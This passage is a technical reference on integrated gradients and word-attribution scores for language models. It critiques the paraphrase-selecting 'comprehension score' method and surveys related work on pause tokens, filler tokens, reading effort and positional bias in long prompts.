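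Integrated gradients could explain the change in output more directly by using one paraphrase as the baseline and the other as the input. This replaces the single gradient in Liu and Chu's approximation with the average gradient between the two prompts, and by completeness, the scores add up to the exact change in output. The two prompts need the same number of tokens, in matching positions, so this works best when the paraphrase only replaces single words.

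### Comparing a rewording with harmless edits

A difference between two sets of scores is hard to interpret without knowing how much a paraphrase alone would change them. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed this with a model's answers. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1 percent of its answers. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not, on its own, evidence of gender bias.

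The size of the edit also affects how often answers change. For one question about patient care, Llama 3.1 8B changed about 6 percent of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5 percent of the tokens, and 14 percent when it altered 60 percent. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens. They applied this control to an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice. They found a significant effect in only 5 of 120 tests, all involving more expressive language and the smaller of the two models.

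The control can still detect strong effects. Swapping the gender changed 87 percent of the smaller model's answers to "Is this patient male?" But the control may miss weak effects, so finding no difference does not prove that gender has no influence.

To show that a polite or more formal instruction has a particular effect on word scores, a researcher has to compare it with other paraphrases of similar size, not just with repeated runs of the same prompt. Yang and colleagues found that the effect of an edit exceeded the random variation between repeated answers in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing. This comparison is especially important for integrated gradients, which gives almost identical scores each time for the same prompt and answer, so any rewording would seem to have an effect when compared with a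 repeated run. The comprehension score, which ranks paraphrases by their word scores, needs the same control.

#### The split-half ceiling

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used another control when they studied models that grade texts. They scored the connections between a model's internal components by their effect on the grade, using gradients but not integrated gradients, and compared the highest-scoring connections across different wordings of the grading prompt.

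To see how much agreement was possible, they randomly split the texts into two halves ten times, each time computing the scores separately for each half with the same prompt and measuring the overlap. For Qwen2.5-7B on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the top 200 connections from the two halves overlapped by 65 to 70 percent. Rewording the instruction gave an overlap of 74.9 percent with the original, while random connections would have given less than 5 percent. Rewording therefore changed the scores no more than using different texts did, so the 74.9 percent overlap doesn't show that rewording changed a quarter of the mechanism.

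Each half contains only half the texts and is therefore noisier, so the split-half result is not a strict upper limit. This could explain how the reworded prompt exceeded it. On Gemma-3-12B, rewording gave overlaps of about 54 to 55 percent across three tasks. Feldhus and colleagues give a ceiling of 65 to 80 percent for these tests, so rewording probably had an effect of its own on that model.

Changing the labels in the prompt had a larger effect. When "Premise" and "Hypothesis" also became "Statement A" and "Statement B", the overlap for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74.9 to 52.4 percent. Across all tasks and both models, changing the labels lowered the overlap for the top 200 connections by 5 to 24 points. These results suggest that a study of paraphrase variance should vary field labels separately from the instructions.

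The same control would work for the words of a system prompt. A researcher could split a set of user messages in half, average each word's integrated gradients score over each half, and measure the difference between the two averages. They could then check whether paraphrasing the system prompt causes a larger difference.

### Measuring the variance of integrated gradients

A sound measurement for current language models would keep the target and baseline under control, so that the remaining differences come from the wording. It could proceed as follows:

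1. Write several paraphrases of each prompt, ask people to confirm that they mean the same, and match their phrases before computing any scores.
2. Score the same two possible answers in every version, using the difference between their logits. Analyse versions in which the model prefers a different answer separately.
3. Use the same kind of baseline throughout and record its output for every version. Repeat the measurement with a second baseline.
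4. Sum the attributions over dimensions and word pieces. Add points to the path until the scores hardly change and the completeness gap is far smaller than the differences between paraphrases.
5. Include a trivial edit, such as an extra line break, and an edit that changes the meaning. Record how many tokens each edit changes.
6. Delete the matched phrases from each version and compare the effects on the target.

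With 100 prompts, each with three paraphrases and the two control edits, there would be 600 versions including the originals. Scoring them all with two baselines and 300 points per baseline would require 360,000 backward passes, which is practical for a small open model. The statistical tests should treat each prompt as one observation, since versions of the same prompt are not independent.

Comparing paraphrases with the control edits shows whether a difference in scores is large or small. Suppose that the scores for matched phrases differ by 0.05 on average after a trivial edit, 0.12 after a paraphrase and 0.60 after a change of meaning. The scores would then be fairly stable, because paraphrasing affects them much less than changing the meaning does. If the three figures were 0.05, 0.50 and 0.60, a large difference between two heatmaps would be poor evidence that the model treats the prompts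 as having different meanings.

Deleting each phrase helps show whether a score changed because the model depends on the new wording differently or because the method divided credit differently. Suppose "vegetarian" scores 1.5 and its paraphrase "without meat" scores 0.8. If deleting either phrase lowers the target by 1.4, the model depends on both equally, and the scores probably differ because of how integrated gradients divides joint effects. If deleting "without meat" lowers the target by only 0.7, the model depends less on that phrase.

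## Choosing a prompt's wording by integrated gradients

If word scores change when someone rewords a prompt, they might also help people choose between wordings. *"Sorry, Come Again?" Prompting* (Rawte, Priya and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that generates paraphrases of a prompt, scores the words in each, and selects the one that the model supposedly understands best. The aim is to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

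The method rests on three premises:

1. The model has read a word well if the word's score is above a threshold.
2. The model comprehends a prompt if it has read all the words well, including the topic words.
3. A model that comprehends a prompt better will make up less.

Rawte and colleagues call the link between scores and comprehension a working hypothesis that "could be subject to further scrutiny".

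The first premise does not fit what integrated gradients measures. In the "not good" example, "good" scored 0, although deleting it changed the output. A word that makes the answer less likely gets a negative score and fails any positive threshold, even if the model depended on it heavily. The average score also depends on the prompt's length. If the scores have to add up to 3, they average 0.3 in a 10-word prompt and 0.15 in a 20-word one, so the model would seem to have read the longer prompt less well.

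The problem with the third premise is that Rawte and colleagues describe the target only as the model's prediction output. If that means whatever answer the model gives, the scores can be just as high for a confident false answer as for a true one.

### Six ways to ask about the Boston Tea Party

Rawte and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "Which individuals possessed the ships that were associated with the Boston Tea Party?" and five paraphrases. They print comprehension scores for three of the six versions:

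| Version | Opening words | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Which individuals possessed the ships" | 0.643 |
| Paraphrase 1 | "Who were the owners of the ships" | 0.756 |
| Paraphrase 2 | "Which individuals were the owners" | not printed |
| Paraphrase 3 | "The Boston Tea Party had a group named after them" | not printed |
| Paraphrase 4 | "Who owned which ships" | not printed |
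| Paraphrase 5 | "What was the identity of those who owned ships" | 0.354 |

The third is not really a paraphrase, because it adds a claim about a group that the original does not mention. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Score every word in each version with ordinary, discretized and sequential integrated gradients, and average the three scores.
2. Write each version as a list with one place for every word that occurs in any of the six. Words missing from a version get 0.
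3. Average the six lists.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between each version's list and the average list.
5. Sort the words into three topics using latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur in the same documents. Multiply each word's score by its weight in the topics, and repeat steps 2 to 4 with the results.
6. Average the two similarities.

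If $v_k$ is the list of word scores for version $k$, $t_k$ is its topic-weighted list, and a bar marks the average over the six versions, then

$$\text{comprehension score}_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(v_k, \bar{v}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(t_k, \bar{t})$$

Paraphrase 1 has the highest score, so the method selects it.

The printed numbers can't all be real results. For the word "Which", the three variants give 0.19, 0.22 and 0.01. Their average is 0.14, but the example prints 0.01, the score from sequential integrated gradients. It also prints the sequential score instead of the average for "individuals" and "Party". The topic similarities are identical to the first similarities to four decimal places. The topic shares for paraphrase 5 add up to 1.18, although in LDA they have to add up to 1. The numbers may be placeholders, in which case the example doesn't show that the method would choose paraphrase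 1.

The published algorithm also differs from the example. It measures each paraphrase's topic similarity to the original prompt, not to the average. It scores only the five paraphrases, although Rawte and colleagues stress that the original may be the best version.

### What the comprehension score rewards

The threshold from the first premise does not appear in the algorithm or the example. It could not affect cosine similarity, which depends only on the proportions between scores. If we divided every word score in all six versions by 100, every word might fall below the threshold, but the comprehension scores would stay the same.

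What the formula rewards is resemblance to the other versions. If all $K$ lists have the same length as vectors, the first similarity is proportional to

$$1 + \sum_{j \neq k} \cos(v_k, v_j)$$

so the version most similar to the others on average gets the highest value. If the lengths differ, versions with larger scores pull the average towards themselves and gain an advantage.

Suppose a paraphraser produces three versions of a question. One contains "owned" and two contain "owners". In each version, that word and "ships" score 0.5, and all other words score 0:

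| Version | "owned" | "owners" | "ships" | Similarity to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned the ships? | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Who were the owners of the ships? | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Who are the owners of the ships? | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 |

The model gives the same weight to ownership in every version, but the first version ranks lower because its word for ownership is in the minority. If the paraphraser had produced two versions with "owned" and one with "owners", the ranking would be reversed. This is the weakness of word-by-word cosine similarity described in the previous section, and here it can change which prompt the method selects.

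Rawte and colleagues say they averaged the three variants as a precaution because they didn't know which one suited their purpose. Averaging makes the scores harder to interpret because the variants measure two different quantities and the average measures neither. Sequential integrated gradients measures roughly the effect of masking each word, and the other two variants don't. For "good" in "not good", the ordinary score is 0 and the sequential score is −1.

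Integrated gradients also requires access to a model's gradients, which are not public for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two of the 21 models in the study. Rawte and colleagues do not explain how they scored words for these two. Their charts of word scores cover 11 models with public weights, including two, GPT Neo and phi-2, that are not among the 21.

### Did the chosen paraphrases reduce fabrication?

In the main experiment, each model continued 2,500 prompts, which were news tweets from the *New York Times*. One tweet described Robert Hébras as one of a handful of people to survive a Nazi massacre in a French village. A model added that he was one of seven men who escaped, but six men escaped. Rawte and colleagues sorted such errors into four categories: persons, locations, numbers and times.

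To check the texts automatically, they sent each prompt to Google and kept the 20 sentences from the search results that were most similar to it. A separate model then judged whether those sentences supported or refuted each sentence the language model had written. These are the average scores over the 21 models:

| Category | Support, original | Support, chosen version | Refute, original | Refute, chosen version |
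|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Location | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Number | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Time | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

All the changes are in the right direction, and the fall from 0.89 to 0.36 for numbers is large. But the scores are not shares of the texts, because the original prompts' scores for persons add up to 1.95 (0.63 for support, 0.54 for refutation and 0.78 for "not enough information"). The scores may be the checking model's average confidence within each category. If so, support could rise from 0.22 to 0.36 without more statements being true.

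The rewording may also have affected the check. If the chosen version replaced the original in the Google search, it could have turned up clearer evidence for the same statements. And rewording can't supply facts that a model never learned. One of the tweets is about events in February 2023, but GPT-2, one of the 21 models, came out in 2019.

The most important missing comparison is with a randomly chosen paraphrase. GPT-3 wrote the paraphrases, and any of them may be clearer than the news tweets. Without this control, we can't tell from the results whether the comprehension score contributed anything.

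*No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial substitute. It tested GPT-4o on 16 question-answering tasks, using both the original questions and versions rewritten by the same model. Average accuracy was 0.681 with the original questions and 0.682 after a plain paraphrase. The effect of paraphrasing varied by task, from a gain of 2.8 points on one version of SQuAD to a loss of 1.6 points on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. Adding detail to the question lowered the average to 0.619. Paraphrasing alone evidently doesn't always improve accuracy, though it could still have helped in the earlier study, which used tweets rather than benchmark questions.

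A plain paraphrase may help with some questions and hurt with others, so a good method for selecting rewrites could help. Cho and colleagues built a program that learned from earlier results which of five kinds of rewrite to use for each question. It scored 0.766, which is hard to interpret because a simpler program that ignored the question's features scored 0.756. None of the five kinds of rewrite averaged more than 0.682 by itself. Choosing among them without looking at the question should not do much better than always using the best one, so some other difference in the evaluation probably contributed.

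### Readability, formality and concreteness

Rawte and colleagues also studied three properties of a prompt's language that they expected to affect comprehension. Readability is the Flesch reading ease score, which dates from 1948:

$$R = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Formality compares parts of speech, each as a percentage of all words:

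$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{nouns} + \text{adjectives} + \text{prepositions} + \text{articles} - \text{pronouns} - \text{verbs} - \text{adverbs} - \text{interjections} + 100)$$

Concreteness is the average of people's ratings of individual words, which range from 1 for abstract words such as "justice" to 5 for words such as "apple".

The two dinner prompts from the previous section show how these formulas behave:

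| Prompt | Readability | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| List three vegetarian dinners | 12.4 | 62.5 |
| Name three dinners without meat | 83.3 | 70.0 |

The first prompt has low readability by the study's cut-offs, and the second has high. Nearly all of the difference comes from the five syllables of "vegetarian". A language model processes tokens, not syllables, so there is little reason to expect the first prompt to be harder for it.

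Rawte and colleagues give inconsistent advice on concreteness. In the abstract, they warn that prompts with low concreteness cause difficulties, but in the results section they recommend scores from 2.2 to 3.3 and say that models do not process more concrete prompts well. Paraphrase 1 of the Boston question has a concreteness score of 2.97, lower than the original's 3.27. Paraphrase 4 scores 3.51, above the recommended range, yet they mark it as correct in the example. They acknowledge that the three properties overlap and that readability was the weakest signal.

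*The Illusionist's Prompt* (2025) describes using the same three properties for the opposite purpose, changing a prompt's language so that models make more factual errors.

*What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, points to other features. It sorted 369,837 questions into risk categories by how often GPT-4o answered paraphrases of them incorrectly. Questions that lacked specific details had 2.4 times the odds of being in a riskier category, and those with complicated clauses had 1.8 times the odds. Rare words, which often slow people down, were only weakly associated with risk, at 1.1 times the odds. The study is observational, so these features may not have caused the errors. Paraphrasing also can't fix the strongest risk factor, missing details, because making a vague question specific requires adding information.

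### Pauses in the prompt

Rawte and colleagues got their largest gains from a second technique, which combined the chosen paraphrases with pause tokens. A pause token has no meaning of its own but gives the model an extra position at which to compute before it answers.

The idea comes from *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023). Adding $M$ pause tokens to the end of a $K$-token prompt makes each layer compute $K + M$ lists of numbers, instead of $K$, before the first answer token. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and tested it on nine tasks. When both the original training and the fine-tuning included pauses, the model improved on eight tasks, with a gain of 18 points on SQuAD. When only the fine-tuning included them, the gains were smaller and appeared on about five tasks.

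Rawte and colleagues added pauses only during fine-tuning. They placed them after conjunctions inside the prompt, by analogy with a person who stops for breath in a long sentence. The number of pauses depended on a measure that they call abstractness:

$$\text{abstractness} = \frac{\delta_1 F + \delta_2 C}{\text{number of words}}$$

$F$ and $C$ are the formality and concreteness of the text before the pause, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are weights. A high value led to two pause tokens, a middle value to five and a low value to ten. The name is misleading because more concrete text gets a higher value. With both weights set to 1, a passage with a formality of 60 and a concreteness of 3 has a value of 6.3 if it is 10 words long and 3.15 if it is 20 words long. A passage may therefore get more pause tokens just because it is longer.

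The study compared several ways of fine-tuning. In its own, reverse proxy-tuning, a small model is fine-tuned first and then used to train the last layer of the large one. These are the support scores:

| Condition | Person | Location | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen paraphrase | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| With pauses and LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
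| With pauses and reverse proxy-tuning | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Every condition with pauses also involved fine-tuning, so the table can't separate the two effects. The last two rows both have pauses, so the difference between them must come from the fine-tuning. Rawte and colleagues describe their results as averages over all 21 models, including GPT-4, but it is unclear how anyone could have trained GPT-4's last layer.

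Begin, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Pause-Tuning for Long-Context Comprehension*, cite the study only as related work. They took the idea of pause tokens from Goyal and colleagues and put a token after every paragraph of a long text in which the model had to find a hidden fact. Pauses combined with fine-tuning improved the scores of Llama 3.1 8B by 3.6 percent on average, while pauses alone lowered them by 1.7 percent. They included the missing control, fine-tuning without pauses, and it lowered the scores by 43 percent. But that model scored only 5.6 out of 10 even on the shortest texts, where the original model scored 10. Something probably went wrong in training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of pauses.

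#### Extra computation or better training?

Some models can use extra tokens without special training. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, added spaces, full stops and similar filler to prompts. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, while a 14-billion-parameter model gained little. Filler worked better just before the word "Answer:" than after it, and more than about 1,000 filler tokens reduced accuracy to roughly chance.

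*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what large models do with filler tokens. On questions that required recalling a number and adding another to it, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54 to about 72 percent. When a question asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, the researchers could detect the first number at the early filler positions, the second at later ones and the sum just before the answer. Copying the internal values at the filler positions from one question into another pushed the model towards the answer to the question they came from, so the model was using those values.

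Filler before the question did not help on these tasks. This is a reason to doubt that pauses in the middle of a prompt help, because a pause token there can use only the words before it. The results are also evidence against treating importance as comprehension, because a row of dots can greatly affect an answer despite having no meaning to comprehend.

Pauses can also help by changing what happens during training. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts pauses into the model's answers instead of the prompts. In a small artificial task, training with pauses made a model forget much less of what it had learned. On mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 51.4 after ordinary fine-tuning and 53.9 with pauses between the steps of the worked answers. The same number of pauses in random places gave 49.7, and pauses at the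 end of the prompt gave 50.5. So an improvement after fine-tuning with pauses is not evidence that the model needed more time to take in the prompt.

### The best case for the method

The strongest support for using word scores this way comes from an older study by some of the inventors of integrated gradients. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) examined a model that answers questions about pictures. Asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, the model correctly answered "very". The word "symmetrical" had a low score, which suggested that the model had ignored it. When the researchers replaced it with "spherical", the model still answered "very".

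They then used the scores to predict which harmless phrases would confuse the model. They put phrases made of words that often had high scores, such as "in not a lot of words", in front of each question. They counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly with each of three such phrases, and accuracy fell from 61.1 percent to 19 percent. Three phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "tell me", reduced it to 46.9 percent. The phrases were not matched for length, but the difference is large and in the direction they had predicted from the scores.

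Word scores can therefore reveal that a model is ignoring a word, and a paraphrase might fix that. Wording can also hide a model's knowledge. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) argues that multiple-choice tests penalise models for unfamiliar phrasing, and proposes scoring every option by its most probable paraphrase. Comparing each version of a prompt with the average could also be useful. If a model handles five versions similarly and the sixth very differently, it may have misinterpreted the sixth. This comparison would require matching phrases across versions first, so that "owned" and "owners" count as the same thing. It would still fail if the model misinterpreted most of the versions.

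Mudrakarta and colleagues tested each suspicion by editing the question and running the model again, which Rawte and colleagues did not do for individual words. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also includes this step. It uses gradients to find the most influential words in two competing answers, has GPT-4o reword them, and checks whether a reward model, which rates answers, now prefers the other answer. The gradients only suggest where to edit, and the reward model's output shows whether the edit mattered.

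No published study appears to have replicated the comprehension score itself.

### An experiment that would test it

A fair test needs questions with known answers, a model with public weights, and paraphrases that people have confirmed mean the same as the original. Fixed answers would remove the need for a web search that might change with the wording. For each question, the model would answer all the versions, and the researchers would compare its accuracy on the version with the highest comprehension score with its accuracy on these alternatives:

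| Alternative | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Original question | whether the whole procedure helps |
| Random paraphrase | whether the selection helps |
| Paraphrase with the lowest score | whether accuracy follows the score |
| Version with the most typical wording, chosen without gradients | whether integrated gradients adds anything |
| Version whose answer has the highest probability | whether a cheaper measure works as well |

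The test would need many questions. Suppose the selected paraphrase and a random one lead to different results on 100 of 1,000 questions, and the selected one is right on 60 of those. That is a gain of 2 percentage points, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. With 2,000 questions and a split of 120 to 80, the probability falls below 1 percent.

The amount of computation also matters. For a 15-word question, with 50 points on each path and one token per word, ordinary and discretized integrated gradients take 50 backward passes each, and the sequential variant takes 750. Scoring six versions with all three methods would take about 5,100 passes. A user could instead ask the model all six versions and take the most common answer, which would require far less computation, so the comprehension score should have to outperform that approach too.

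A separate test could examine the first premise. Researchers would set a threshold in advance and replace words that score below it with words that change the correct answer. In the Boston question, "owned" could become "built". If the model's answer still named the owners, the model would not have used the word, as the premise predicts. If the answer named the shipbuilders or was "I don't know", the model would have used a word that the method counts as poorly read.

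## Whether a word score measures reading effort

The idea that a model reads some words well and others badly comes from research on people. Psychologists measure how long readers look at each word and treat longer times as a sign of more effort. Rawte and colleagues call a word well read if its integrated gradients score is high, but that score measures a share of the model's output, not time or work. The score could still be a useful stand-in for effort if the two rose and fell together.

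### Effort in human readers

A reader's eyes pause on one spot for a fraction of a second, called a fixation, then jump to the next. Researchers usually make the eye-mind assumption, which is that readers fixate on whatever they are processing, and for longer when the processing is harder. De Langis and Kang (2022), in *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles*, point out one known exception, which is that eye movements do not reflect the work of retrieving something from memory.

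Suppose someone looks at the name "Wojciechowski" for 250 milliseconds, shifts to another part of it for 180, reads on, and later comes back for 200. The standard measures give different results:

| Measure | What it counts | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation | the first pause on the word | 250 |
| Gaze duration | all pauses before the eyes first leave the word | 430 |
| Rereading time | all pauses after the eyes have left it once | 200 |
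| Total fixation time | all pauses on the word | 630 |

Early eye-tracking measures such as the first fixation mostly reflect low-level processing of the word, while later ones such as rereading reflect how readers fit its meaning into the text.

People look longer at long and rare words and often skip short ones, which accounts for much of the variation in reading time. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 people reading chatbot answers and found a correlation of 0.43 between a word's length and its total reading time.

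Readers also slow down at words they did not expect. The usual measure of this is surprisal, which is the difficulty measure from the start of this reference under its usual name in psychology:

$$\text{surprisal}(w_t) = -\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

To test whether surprisal measures reading effort, researchers predict reading times from properties such as word length and frequency, then add surprisal and check how much the predictions improve. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) uses four English data sets, including OneStop, which has eye movements from 180 people and texts totaling about 35,000 words. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) found that surprisal also predicts reading times in three collections of Chinese texts, after earlier studies had found no effect.

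Surprisal only partly measures reading effort, and better language models do not necessarily improve it. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that early studies found stronger models predicted reading times better, but surprisal values from today's larger models fit worse. Word frequency alone seems to explain much of the effect. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) reviews evidence that predictions from a model's inner layers can match reading times more closely than those from its last layer.

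A word's importance to the answer can easily differ from the effort it takes to read. Consider the prompt "Mr Wojciechowski's train leaves from platform 4. Which platform does he need?" The name is slow to read, but replacing it with "Smith" would leave the answer unchanged. The "4" takes hardly any time to read, yet the answer depends on it entirely. De Langis and Kang similarly found that their readers looked for a long time at names, usernames and film titles, even though they had been told to pay attention to the style of the texts. Surprisal is a better model-based estimate than word scores of how hard a prompt is for people to read.

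### What effort could mean in a model

In a language model, the closest equivalent to the time a reader's eyes rest on a word is the amount of computation used on a token. This amount hardly varies in a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) notes that such models apply a fixed number of layers to every token. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, "the" and "not" both go through 126 layers.

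There are two small exceptions, and neither depends on a word's importance. Later tokens take slightly more computation because each attention head has more positions to combine, 500 for the 500th token and 10 for the 10th. Words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces also take more computation in total. If "Wojciechowski" has five tokens, it goes through the layers as five separate lists of numbers, while "4" goes through as one, so the model uses more computation on the irrelevant name than on the platform number.

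Word scores can change even when the model's computation stays the same. Before it picks its next token, the model processes the prompt about Dave in the same way whether the analyst later computes scores for the answer "golf" or "hiking", but the two sets of scores differ. Changing the baseline also changes the scores without affecting how the model processes the real prompt. A measure of reading effort would stay the same in both cases.

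#### Models that give tokens different amounts of computation

Some newer designs do vary the amount of computation per token. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) replaces a stack of different layers with one block that the model can apply repeatedly. A small network called a router, trained together with the rest of the model, sets how many times each token goes through the block. *T-LoopFormer* (2026) also uses a router, which sets the number of passes before the first one, based on the token's state at that point. A token that has dropped out cannot return. The 2026 paper on learned token routing instead scales each layer's update up or down for each token. Its model learned to skip 20 percent of the updates without any reward for doing so, but the tests used text divided into single characters, so the results are weak evidence about words.

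Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, measured how many passes tokens need. He trained a small looped model without a router and compared its predictions for the next token after each pass, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_i = \sum_t p_i(t) \log \frac{p_i(t)}{p_{i-1}(t)}$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ after pass $i$. If $D_i$ is close to zero, another pass has hardly changed the prediction. At half of the positions, the prediction had settled by about the sixth pass. After eight passes, 10 percent were still changing, and after sixteen, 0.1 percent were. On average, whitespace settled first and content words last. When Logan froze each position's prediction as soon as it had settled, the model needed an average of 4.94 passes to match the quality of running eight passes on every token.

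This is the closest analogue to reading effort found in a language model so far, but it comes from a single training run of one small model. It also concerns how quickly the model's prediction of the next token settles. After "San", that prediction may settle quickly because "Francisco" is such a likely continuation, which doesn't mean that "San" itself was easy to process.

#### Settling layers in ordinary models

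Researchers can look for something similar in models with a fixed number of layers. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, convert the list of numbers after each layer into next-token probabilities, as the model itself does only after the last layer. They then find the first layer $l$ at which these probabilities are close to the final ones:

$$c = \min\{\, l : D_l \le 0.5 \,\}$$

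where $D_l$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If $c$ falls in roughly the last 15 percent of layers, they call the token a deep-thinking token. In a 36-layer model, that means layer 31 or later.

In Chen and colleagues' example, function words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers after an equals sign and the final answer settled late. Across eight model variants and four sets of difficult science and mathematics questions, answers with a higher share of deep-thinking tokens were more often correct. The average correlation with correctness was 0.69 for this share and −0.59 for answer length. These figures overstate how strong the relationship is for individual answers, because Chen and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between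 answers. For one model on one set of questions, the correlation for deep-thinking tokens was −0.66.

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the most probable token must match the final one and stay the same in every later layer. Under the rule of Chen and colleagues, a token counts as settled even if its probabilities move away again. How often tokens settle late depends on the model. The share that settled only in the top quarter of the layers ranged from 33 percent in Llama 3.1 8B to 85 percent in gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

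Both studies measure the tokens a model writes, not the words of its prompt. The same calculation would work at prompt positions, but it would show at which layer the model's prediction of the next prompt word stops changing. Even if the prediction settles at an early layer, an ordinary model saves no computation, because the token still goes through all the remaining layers.

### Two inferences from a heatmap

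By the dummy axiom, a clearly non-zero score means that the output depends on the word somewhere on the path between the baseline and the prompt, provided that the integration error is small. This partly supports people who look at a heatmap and conclude that the model read the dark words, but it doesn't support the conclusion they also tend to draw, that the model skipped the pale ones.

A word can have that kind of influence even if the model doesn't account for its context. For example, a model might wrongly answer "yes" to the prompt "The hotel was anything but excellent. Was the guest happy?" The word "excellent" would probably have the highest score for that answer, even though the model failed to account for "anything but".

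The second conclusion, that the model skipped the low-scoring words, can fail in at least four ways:

| Prompt | Output scored | Word with a low score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The board sanctioned the trip. Did it go ahead?" | "yes" minus "no" | sanctioned | opposite effects cancel |
| "Use French. Reply only in French. Stay in French. Say hello." | "Bonjour" | each "French" | the prompt repeats the information |
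| "Leila is a dentist in Lyon. What is her job?" | "dentist" | Lyon | the model stores the word but does not need it |
| "Diplomats signed the treaty in Vienna in 1815. Give the year, then the city." | "1815" | Vienna | the word matters to a later part of the answer |

"Sanctioned" can mean either approved or penalised. If the first sense contributes 0.8 towards "yes" and the second contributes 0.8 towards "no", the word's total is zero, much like the score of "good" in "not good". In the French example, the three mentions share the credit, so each gets about a third if the model treats them alike. The treaty example is the easiest to fix, because scoring the city as well as the year would show the influence of "Vienna".

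The example about Leila shows most clearly that the scores do not measure processing. A model that writes from left to right computes its internal representation of "Lyon" from that word and the words before it, so the question, which comes later, cannot change it. If the question were "Where does she work?", the model would compute the same numbers for "Lyon", but the word's score for the new answer might be the highest in the prompt. The low score for the first question therefore reflects that question, not how the model processed "Lyon".

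To show that a model ignores a word, researchers would have to change it, as Mudrakarta and colleagues did with "symmetrical", and ask the model several questions whose correct answers depend on that word.

### Lost in the middle

The best-known evidence that models neglect parts of a prompt comes from changing the order of documents. Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 could fall by more than 20 percentage points when that document was in the middle, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). People often describe this effect, known as "lost in the middle", as a failure to read the middle of a long prompt.

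The effect is now much smaller, at least in prompts of moderate length. Li and colleagues tested eight models with 20 documents per question, placing the relevant one at five different positions. These are the gaps in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points:

| Model | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
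| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Most of the models still did slightly better when the document came first or last. Models that wrote out long reasoning before answering were less sensitive to position. With 500 questions per language, a gap of about 2 points may be partly chance.

The new test may also have been easier than the old one. Li and colleagues filled the prompt with randomly chosen documents, which are easier to rule out than search results on the same topic. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that accuracy drops most for information in the middle when the input takes up no more than half of the text a model can handle. In longer inputs, the advantage of the beginning fades and accuracy is highest for information near the end. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews research reporting that the effect of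 position can be marginal in practical search systems, where misleading passages are subject to the same bias as useful ones.

These experiments are good evidence about how models use information, because they change the position of the same document and check whether the answer is still right. They do not show that models process the middle less, since every document goes through the same layers wherever it appears. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) argues that the position effect comes from the retrieval tasks in a model's training data, not from a real loss of information. On this account, training teaches the model to draw mostly on the beginning and the end.

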